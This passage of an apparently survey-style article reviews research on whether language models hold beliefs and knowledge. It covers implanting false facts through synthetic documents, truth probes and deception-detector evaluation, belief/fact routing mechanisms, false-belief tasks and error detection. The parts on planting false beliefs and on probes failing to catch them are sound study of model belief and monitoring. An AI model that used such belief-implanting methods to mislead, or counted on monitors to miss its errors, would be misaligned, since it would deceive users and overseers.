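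First they tested whether the model used the new fact without being asked about it. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Then they challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

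Direct edits did badly throughout. The prompt worked well for indirect questions, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. Beliefs implanted through documents mostly survived both kinds of test, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

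An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for claims that were only in the prompt, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief will hold up under challenge. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of these topics, then tested it on the one left out. Including true implanted facts stopped the probe from succeeding just by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

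These adversarial probes detected most of the false facts. They missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff. This is probably because those facts conflict with less of what the model had already learned. Nothing in the original training data contradicts a claim about a later event, and only a few documents contradict a claim about a recent one, whereas an inverse cube law conflicts with a great deal of physics that the model has retained.

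The passes are less impressive than they sound, because the model had no earlier knowledge that contradicted the claims about later events, and many of them seemed plausible to it before any training. The failures are also ambiguous. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could pick up traces of this in a claim that the model fully accepts. Slocum and colleagues warn that even if a probe can distinguish a claim, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implanted belief took hold is about as hard as checking for any other belief, and that the model may still be playing a role.

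### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can also test a model's beliefs without looking inside it. Someone who thinks that a patient probably has kidney disease should give a high probability when asked for one, recommend a test, and accept a bet at good odds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single hidden number could account for all of a model's answers to such questions.

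They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked nine models for 16 answers. Three were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions, some with stated costs or betting odds. Each case i has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which represents the model's credence. The chance that the model says yes to decision j is given by

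logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z_i),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), α_j sets how readily the model says yes to that question, and β_j, which must be positive, sets how sharply its answer depends on z. If β is 2 and α is 2.77, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2. At z = 0.1 it says yes about 16 per cent of the time, and at z = 0.4 about 88 per cent. The equation is restrictive on purpose, because a flexible enough formula could encode almost any pattern of answers in one number.

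The researchers fitted α and β on some cases. In new cases, they estimated z from the probability judgements alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Weaker models did far worse on both measures. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't help.

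The framing of a decision also affected weaker models. Acting when the probability is at least 20 per cent is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins four points or loses one, but these models often needed a higher credence to take the bet. In the most capable models, such differences mostly disappeared, and one stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance.

This is the best evidence so far that capable models have something that functions as a credence, and it would impress interpretationists, who hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs explain. But it is evidence of consistency across questions rather than persistence over time. The model received the patient's details again with every question, so it could have made a new estimate each time. The hidden number also needn't be accurate, since a model that consistently overestimated the risk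 to older patients would fit the equation just as well.

### Whose belief is it?

Part of the disagreement is over what would hold the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several candidates. One is the model itself, whose weights are the same in every conversation. Another is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, regardless of which computers run it. Because models adopt characters to suit the context, they add two candidates that involve a persona, one tied to a conversation and one to the model.

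When a belief should reappear depends on what it belongs to. If it belongs to the model, it should appear in new conversations and whichever persona is speaking. If it belongs to a conversation, it should persist when the persona changes but be absent from a new conversation. If it belongs to a persona, it should appear only when that persona is speaking.

By this test, general scientific knowledge looks like the model's own, since it persisted through the conversation about chakras. The opinions in the debate about consciousness look like the personas', because the readings changed with the speaker within a conversation. Some estimates depend partly on the particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from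 differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those given after another, so the estimates also depended on the shared weights.

A case in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) is harder to classify. Sutradhar and Roger used documents about thousands of false facts to train a model with 8 billion weights to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. When they tested it on facts it hadn't trained on, the share of answers to simple questions that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were also no more prominent in the model's middle layers when it stated these facts than when it stated real ones. The belief disappears without the tag, so it seems to belong to the conversation, but the tendency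 to form it is in the weights. The belief was also less resistant to a user's objections than one implanted by training on that fact alone.

One could deny that personas have beliefs at all. A novelist can write convincingly as Darwin without creating a second person who believes in the aether, and a model might likewise have one set of beliefs and a good understanding of what its characters think. This view fits ordinary role-play, where the characters' false beliefs stayed closer to the false end of the probe's scale. It fits character training less well, because that training made the model more likely to deny modern facts that its character wouldn't have accepted. If a developer trained one character so thoroughly that it appeared in every conversation, there would be no separate author whose beliefs could be compared with the character's.

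## Do models keep what someone believes apart from what is so?

A novelist writing as Darwin has to remember both that Darwin believed in the aether and that there is no aether. A model needs a similar ability to report other people's beliefs, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. False beliefs are the real test of this ability, because a model can report a true belief just by reporting the fact.

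### Confirming what a user believes

In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. The benchmark uses 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, in 13 tasks. In some tasks the model must judge whether a claim is true, in others whether a person believes it, and in others what one person knows about another's knowledge. For example, a model told "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" should answer no to "Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" and yes to "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"

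The table combines figures from the paper and from Nature Asia's 2025 press release of the same title. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Task | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a true claim as true | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Recognise a false claim as false | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Confirm another person's false belief | 95% | 79% |
| Confirm the user's own false belief | 62.6% | 52.5% |

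GPT-4o confirmed that users held a belief 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the rate was over 90 per cent for true beliefs and 14.4 per cent for false ones. The models corrected users instead of confirming that they held the false belief.

These results don't fit well with the idea that models confuse what someone believes with what is true. A newer model that confirms 95 per cent of the time that Mary holds a false belief must be able to separate her beliefs from the facts. Something about the first person interferes with this ability.

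### Answering a different question

Someone who asks an assistant "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" probably wants to know whether they are right rather than what they believe, and developers train assistants to correct mistakes. A model that can distinguish belief from fact might therefore still check the claim.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models on KaBLE's questions about the user's own beliefs, but varied the verb across 18 expressions, as in "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" For each expression, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false claims from their accuracy on true ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain", 28 for "believe" and −14 for "seriously doubt".

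The negative gap for doubt is what fact-checking would produce. Suppose a user says, "I seriously doubt that Paris is the capital of France. Do I seriously doubt that?" A model that checks the claim finds that it is true and wrongly answers no, because there is nothing to doubt. If the claim is instead that Sydney is the capital of Australia, doubt is appropriate, and the model correctly answers yes, but for the wrong reason. A model that avoided saying yes whenever the question contained a falsehood would have done worse on false claims here too.

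The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of responses, 42.9 per cent mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. But a feature of the question could cause both the checking and the error, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. The table shows accuracy on false claims.

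| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking gives a model no information about what the user believes or how belief differs from truth. If the model could interpret "Do I believe that X?" only as a question about whether X is true, the instruction would leave it with nothing to answer. The large improvement suggests that the model could already interpret the question both ways and had used the wrong interpretation.

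A weakness in this argument is that the correct answer to all of these questions is yes. A model that stopped checking facts and just agreed with the user would improve as much as one that had started to track the user's beliefs. Questions whose correct answer is no, such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?", would distinguish the two.

Another of Nguyen and Salim's experiments partly addresses this problem. They weakened the attention from a model's answer to the words of the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of false beliefs that the model confirmed from 59 to 71 per cent. When they asked the same model whether the false claims were true, where the right answer is no, its accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. A general shift towards answering yes would have lowered it more. However, the other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

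The result for "vaguely remember" may not be entirely a mistake. Linguists call a verb factive if using it commits the speaker to the truth of what follows. "Know" is the standard example, and "remember" is usually factive too. Nobody can remember that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't, and a pedantic model could reasonably tell a user who claims to that they only seem to remember it. This would help explain why the expression has the widest gap, and why it still has the lowest score in the table when the instructions forbid fact-checking. It can't explain the result for "am certain", because people are often certain of false things.

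### A slot and a router

Steele and colleagues, whose sentence about Anna's cup appeared at the start, looked for the separation inside models with 7 and 14 billion weights. They gave the models texts such as

Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.

and had them complete one of three sentences: "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or simply "The cup is". The models usually completed the last one with the real colour.

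The researchers first searched for the part of the activations that holds the colour. When a model has read that Anna believes the cup is blue, they replace a small slice of its activations with the same slice from a run where she believes the cup is red, and the model then answers "red". They found this slice using only questions about belief, then tested it on questions about reality. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, its effect on answers about reality was 89 to 95 per cent as large as its effect on answers about belief. The slice therefore works like a slot for the colour, and doesn't control whether that colour is Anna's belief or the truth.

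They found that control in the last word of the question. The researchers start with the text above and the neutral ending "The cup is", which the model would complete with "red". They then run the model on a second text, such as one in which Ben believes a bowl is green, and copy a different slice from that run into the first run. If the slice does nothing, the answer stays "red". If it carries a colour, the answer becomes "green". If it carries an instruction to read out the belief, the answer becomes "blue", which is Anna's belief and doesn't appear in Ben's text.

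The answer became "blue" every time and never "green". A corresponding slice from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief to the real colour. Steele and colleagues call these slices routers. The two routers are largely separate, since using one in place of the other recovered at most 28 per cent of the effect.

Deleting a router shows whether a model depends on it in normal operation. In OLMo-2, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, and deleting the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 per cent. Deleting a random slice of the same size had almost no effect. A router found with the word "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model tested. These results are better evidence that models use a distinction than any of the results on truth directions, although they cover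 a much narrower range of sentences, mostly about the colours of objects, with one check on materials.

Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the colour words, and it identified perfectly whether each word belonged to a belief or to reality. But the part of the activations there that controlled the answer did not reflect this distinction, so the probe would have been misleading about where the model used it.

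The slot also holds beliefs that the text never states. In other texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of the painters. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. In models without assistant training, a slice trained on stated beliefs also changed the answers about these inferred ones, and vice versa, keeping 74 to 97 per cent of its original effect.

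It is less clear that the router is specific to belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared belief with other contexts in which an object can have a different colour, such as a film, the past and an imagined alternative. A slice trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others, and belief didn't stand out. Transfer scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 depending on the model family. The models may therefore use a broader category than belief, something like "according to this person, picture or story".

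Philosophers have a reason to treat belief as a special case. If Anna's neighbour is the thief, a painting of her neighbour is, on one natural reading, a painting of the thief. But Anna can believe that her neighbour is kind without believing that the thief is kind, because she may not know they are the same person. A model might handle this difference using some other part of the network, but questions about the colour of a cup can't test whether it does.

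### Belief heads

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also found the separation, but in a different kind of component. In *Mechanist*, they built a team of AI agents that proposes explanations of how models work and tests them with experiments. One of the agents' projects was about attention heads, the units that make up each attention component.

In each text, someone's belief contradicts a fact that the model should know. For example, the 2026 World Cup final was held in New Jersey, but the text says that James believes it is held in Los Angeles. The text then continues with either "James thinks the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in". The agents built these questions from 227 facts and checked whether the model gave the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

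In Pythia-1B, a small open model, they found one head that mattered for questions about belief and three that mattered for questions about reality.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on belief | Accuracy on reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| The belief head | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The three reality heads | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The model predicted ordinary text almost as well after either removal, and removing random heads had little effect on the two tasks. The low scores were below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Without the belief head, the model usually said that James thinks the final is in New Jersey.

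The rise to 1.00 suggests that the three reality heads don't select between belief and fact. They seem to push the model towards the fact whichever question it is answering, which helps with questions about reality and hurts with questions about belief. Removing the belief head made answers about reality slightly worse, so that head doesn't simply do the opposite. If it just pushed the model towards the stated belief, removing it should have improved those answers.

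The agents also found a single belief head in six other models, but not in the smallest Pythia, which was poor at the task. The reality heads were more spread out in larger models. There were three in OLMo-1B, but the agents had to remove 25 to get a comparable effect in OLMo-7B.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The accounts of a belief head and of a slot or router needn't conflict, since a head is a part of the network that moves information and a slot or router is a part of the activations that holds it. Some head has to move information into the router, and the belief head could be one that does.

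But differences between the tasks could produce different mechanisms. The texts about the cup include both colours, and the model has to choose between them, whereas the texts about the World Cup include only the false answer, so the model has to recall the true one from its weights. The reality heads in Pythia-1B may therefore be doing factual recall, which the cup task never requires.

The belief questions about the World Cup also allow a shortcut. After "James believes the final is held in Los Angeles", a model can complete "James thinks the final is held in" by finding the similar earlier phrase and copying what followed it. A head that only did this would look like a belief head. Adding a second person with a different false belief would make the shortcut less reliable.

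There is some evidence that small models need the text to state what a character believes. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested Pythia models on stories where a character doesn't see someone move an object and the text never says where the character thinks it is. Pythia models of every size performed at chance. Steele and colleagues found that three models with 3 billion weights couldn't reliably work out what a character named Carol believed from what she saw, whereas three with 7 billion could. The Pythia models also trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models that did better, so size isn't the only factor.

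So the belief heads in Pythia-1B probably handle reports of belief, while the slot in larger models also handles beliefs the model has inferred. Qwen2.5-3B would be a good model for comparing the mechanisms directly, because it was the main model in the work on films and the past, and Mechanist found a belief head in it. Researchers could remove that head and see whether the router still works.

The largest models in Mechanist's tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made almost no errors about reality but scored only 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 on belief. These were multiple-choice questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of the small models. By contrast, Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes about what Carol believed. A tendency to fact-check would explain both results, because the models have prior knowledge of where the World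 Cup final was but not of Carol's cup.

### "Thinks", "looks for" and "knows"

Rivière and colleagues took their stories from the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for children. John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket. In some versions John sees this, and in others he doesn't. The passage ends with either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the model should complete it with "box" only if John didn't see the move.

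Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 such passages. The answers of 14 of the models depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and people 82.7 per cent.

Models were also more likely to choose the box, where the book no longer was, after "thinks" than after "looks for", whatever John had seen. People did the same, with an effect almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. One explanation is that "thinks" suggests John may be wrong, because a speaker who was sure he was right could have said "knows".

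The models seem to have learned from text that the word "thinks" hints at a false belief, which makes the false-belief task easier to pass for the wrong reason. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights did better than chance on false beliefs when the passage said "thinks", but worse than chance when it said "looks for". Later training improved the 13-billion-weight model's answers in the harder "looks for" version. Before that training, the model also made mistakes about the person who had moved the book and therefore knew where it was. Its answers about this person changed with the word "thinks" and with what the other character, John, had seen, so it evidently hadn't kept the two people's beliefs fully separate.

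Neither study compares "think" with "know", because no passage in either one ends with "John knows". KaBLE does include questions about knowledge, and in *Belief in the Machine*, an earlier version of the KaBLE paper, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) concluded that models did not firmly grasp that knowledge requires truth. But false claims complicate these questions. If a user says "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia", the user is wrong about knowing it, so the model's answer has to follow either the meaning of "know" or the model's own information about Australia.

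A cleaner test would use claims that the model can't check, such as "Anna knows the cup is blue. Ben thinks the cup is red. The cup is". A model that treats "know" as factive should continue with "blue", whichever sentence comes first. Researchers could then look for a router that treats Anna's knowledge, but not Ben's belief, as reality.

### Moore's paradox

When people sincerely say that a cup is red, they also show that they believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that breaking this connection sounds strange. Someone can sensibly say "It is raining, but Anna doesn't believe that it is", but not "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the second sentence could also be true, since it often rains without people realising. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and "I don't believe that it is" then denies this.

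A model that judged sentences only by whether they could be true would accept Moore sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 200 of these sentences, each presented as sincerely said by a speaker. Overall, the models said that they made sense less often than harmless sentences ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three kinds in the same order. Rewording the Moore sentences didn't generally make the models accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognising a famous string of words.

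The models' responses also depended on whether Robin was asserting a sentence or just reading it aloud. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This is fine because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing first and by 40 when they didn't. For a harmless sentence in the same setting, it rose by 6 and 15 points, respectively. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with written reasoning and rose by 10 without it.

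Zheng and colleagues then examined whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations Robin might be in and asked separately what Robin would say in each situation and which situation was likely given what Robin said. Someone who interprets a sentence by considering who would say it should give matching answers.

In one situation, Robin has seen the evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still can't believe it. Most models answered that Robin would say the skywalk isn't safe, and ruled out Robin saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when told that Robin had said this, many of the same models accepted the situation as a possible explanation. Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, the models accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations they should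 have excluded, depending on the model family, and with it, between 27 and 58 per cent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences and apply it.

That seems likely, but the mismatch is weaker evidence for it than the mentions of Moore. A listener who hears a strange sentence has to explain it somehow, and the skywalk is one of the better explanations. Some philosophers even argue that Robin's remark would be rational. If people answered the two questions separately, their answers might not match either, and it would help to know how often they do.

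The success with the worksheet is inconclusive because the philosophical literature also discusses reading aloud, so a model could have learned the exception along with the rule. An invented convention would be a better test. Suppose that in some game, "flagging" a claim means vouching that two people told it to you. "I flag that the gate is closed, but only Ben told me" would then be odd for the same kind of reason as Moore's sentence, but a model couldn't have learned the answer from what philosophers have written about Moore's sentence.

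## Do models distinguish knowing from guessing?

To find out whether language models internally separate facts they have learned from guesses, researchers need some idea of what knowing would be.

### Five definitions and a lucky guess

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions to language models. They count a model as believing a claim if it is much more confident in that claim than in the alternatives. On each definition, a model knows a claim under these conditions:

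- True belief (Crispin Sartwell): the claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it.
- Justified true belief: the claim is true, the model believes it, and the model or an analysis of it can supply a rationale.
- Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson): the model's store of knowledge contains the claim. On this view knowledge explains belief and justification, so nobody can define it in terms of them.
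- Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski): the claim is true, the model believes it, and only an aim at truth led to the belief.
- Useful prediction (J. L. Austin): the claim is a true belief, and so, probably, are the relevant claims that follow from it.

Fierro and colleagues tried three of these on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. As an example of a lucky guess, suppose someone asks the model where Brenda Johnston was born, and it has no information about her. It gives "Portland" a probability of 4 per cent, slightly more than any other city, and Portland happens to be right.

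| Definition | Platypuses are mammals | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Not known: the model also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do | Not known: 4 per cent is too low for belief |
| Justified true belief | Known: the model explained the classification correctly | Not known: no belief and no rationale |
| Basic | Known, if the store contains whatever the model outputs | Known, on the same reading |
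| Virtue | Unclear without knowing what caused the answer | Not known |
| Prediction | Known: the rule about eggs holds for nearly all mammals | Not known: no belief |

The verdict in the top row is harsh, because "Mammals don't lay eggs" may be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "dogs have four legs", in which case the model's answers don't conflict. Requiring the model to believe everything that follows also brings back the problem of logical omniscience. The "basic" row is too lenient, because a store that contains every output also contains falsehoods, and Williamson himself holds that people can know only truths. Fierro and colleagues advise against using that version.

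They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. Virtue was the most popular definition among philosophers, accepted by 62 per cent of them and 57 per cent of computer scientists. Justified true belief was accepted by 47 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists. True belief was accepted by 52 per cent of computer scientists but rejected by 49 per cent of philosophers. Philosophers also rejected the prediction definition (60 per cent) and the basic one (84 per cent). The wording may have affected some of these answers. For example, the statement about prediction included "useful", which could have suggested that all knowledge must serve some practical goal.

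Of the philosophers, 11 per cent said that language models had knowledge at the time, and 54 per cent said they didn't. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34 per cent saying models had knowledge and 31 per cent saying they didn't. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists). The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists and research groups, so the percentages are a rough guide to either profession.

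All five exclude the guess about Portland, except the basic definition when it is read crudely. A model that produced recalled facts and guesses through different internal processes would at least have a basis for distinguishing knowing from guessing.

### Predicting one's own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model could learn to predict its own success. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions from a 52-billion-parameter model, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, the predictions separated those it usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. Without further training, the score was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on completing stories.

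The model may have learned mainly which questions are hard for anyone. To check, the researchers trained two models with 12 billion weights each on different text and compared their predictions on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's predicted chance of being right was about 46 or 48 per cent on questions that only it got right, and about 41 per cent on questions that only the other got right. The predictions therefore reflected some information specific to each model, but not much.

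A model can also answer correctly without knowing the answer. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 (one with divisors other than 1 and itself), a model that picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal already in the model. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for entries that were active on one group and inactive on the other. One entry responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both entries distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types.

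Steering with these directions changed the model's behavior. With the "unknown" direction added, the 2-billion-weight version declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. With the "known" direction added, it invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name in later heads, including some that normally retrieve facts about it. But steering required adding a vector about twice as long as the activations, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight version and in a Llama model.

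In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks the assistant a question, features that promote an apology for not knowing are active by default, but features for familiar people and topics can suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the suppressing features. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers activated the suppressing features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

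This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

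These are individual cases, and the explanation is incomplete. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Still, the Karpathy case suggests that the model judges whether it knows a fact partly by an easier test, whether the name is familiar.

### Recall that can be wrong

Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied such errors on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). A model might associate Barack Obama with Chicago, where he lived for many years. Because of that association, it would correctly answer that he lived there, but wrongly answer that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. If a model instead invents a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, its answer isn't based on a strong association with her name.

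The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the final word of the prompt to the person's name and measured how far this changed the model's probabilities for the next token. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities before (P) and after (Q) with their average M:

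JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The sums run over all possible tokens. If there were only two tokens, and blocking the name changed their probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the divergence would be 0.53. If they changed only to (0.8, 0.2), it would be about 0.01. The researchers called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

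This masking test guarantees that associated errors depend heavily on the name, so that dependence isn't a separate finding. The researchers therefore ran patching tests, in which they corrupted the activations at the name or at the final word, one layer at a time. Corrupting the points that mattered for correct answers also changed the associated errors, but it changed the unassociated errors much less. The patching test at the name is not fully independent of the masking test, because corrupting the name's activations and blocking attention to them interrupt the same flow of information.

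Other measurements were consistent with this. By layer 25, correct answers and associated errors had both spread out in activation space, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. Unassociated errors were more similar to one another, at about 0.5, which suggests that the model's activations depended more on the form of the question than on the person. The researchers also trained classifiers to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and tested several simpler signals. The table shows AUROC scores for Llama.

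| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the final word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those where it would have made an associated error. That was close to the 29.5 per cent it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for questions of that kind only to 33 per cent.

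These results suggest that the models have a category closer to "recalled" than to "known", since recalled answers can be false. Even a true answer may be lucky if it comes from an association. A model that answers "Chicago" to every question about Obama and a city will sometimes be right, but the same association would produce "Chicago" when the correct answer is another city. Like Smith's belief about the ten coins, such an answer could be confident and true without being knowledge.

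Whether recall is reliable enough for a reliabilist depends on the subject and the question. For the most popular people, Llama answered 52 per cent of questions correctly and made associated errors on 14 per cent. If nearly all the correct answers came from recall, recall was right about 79 per cent of the time. Associated errors made up 29 per cent of all errors about these people, but about 1 per cent for the least popular. A monitor that misses these errors would therefore do worst on the subjects people ask about most.

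The evidence for a pure "recalled" category is incomplete. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations contain some sign that an associated answer is wrong, and a better probe might find more. The study also grouped all correct answers together, whether or not they depended strongly on the name. Correct guesses would be especially useful for telling whether the activations mark recall or truth, because they should resemble unassociated errors in the first case and correctly recalled facts in the second.

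### Predicting errors from activations

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had reported better results for error detection. They tested four models on ten sets of questions and found that probes detected errors best when applied to the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model on trivia, a probe there scored 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a probe at the end of the question and 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

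A probe can score well overall and still be poor at detecting associated errors, the ones that matter most, if most errors are unassociated. For example, a probe that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.89 on the mixture that Cheang and colleagues found in Llama.

Orgad and colleagues also classified the trivia errors by sampling 30 answers to each question. Across the models, a probe scored 0.84 to 0.90 at recognising questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The hard cases look similar in both studies, in that the model repeatedly gives the same false answer and little inside the model distinguishes that answer from a fact.

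Another experiment is harder to explain by recall alone. For each question, the researchers used the probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. In some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over other ways of choosing. Familiarity with the name can't explain the gain, because the name was the same for all 30 answers. If the most frequent answer is the one with the strongest association, a simple preference for the strongest association can't explain it either, because the probe often chose a rarer answer. The probe seems to have detected something about whether the particular answer was right.

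A probe trained to detect errors on one task also worked on tasks that needed similar skills, such as a different set of factual questions. On other tasks, it rarely detected errors better than the model's output probabilities did. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness. Poor transfer does not establish this, since general and specialised truth directions can coexist, but it is a good reason not to trust an error detector on a new kind of task.

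### Ignorance and chance

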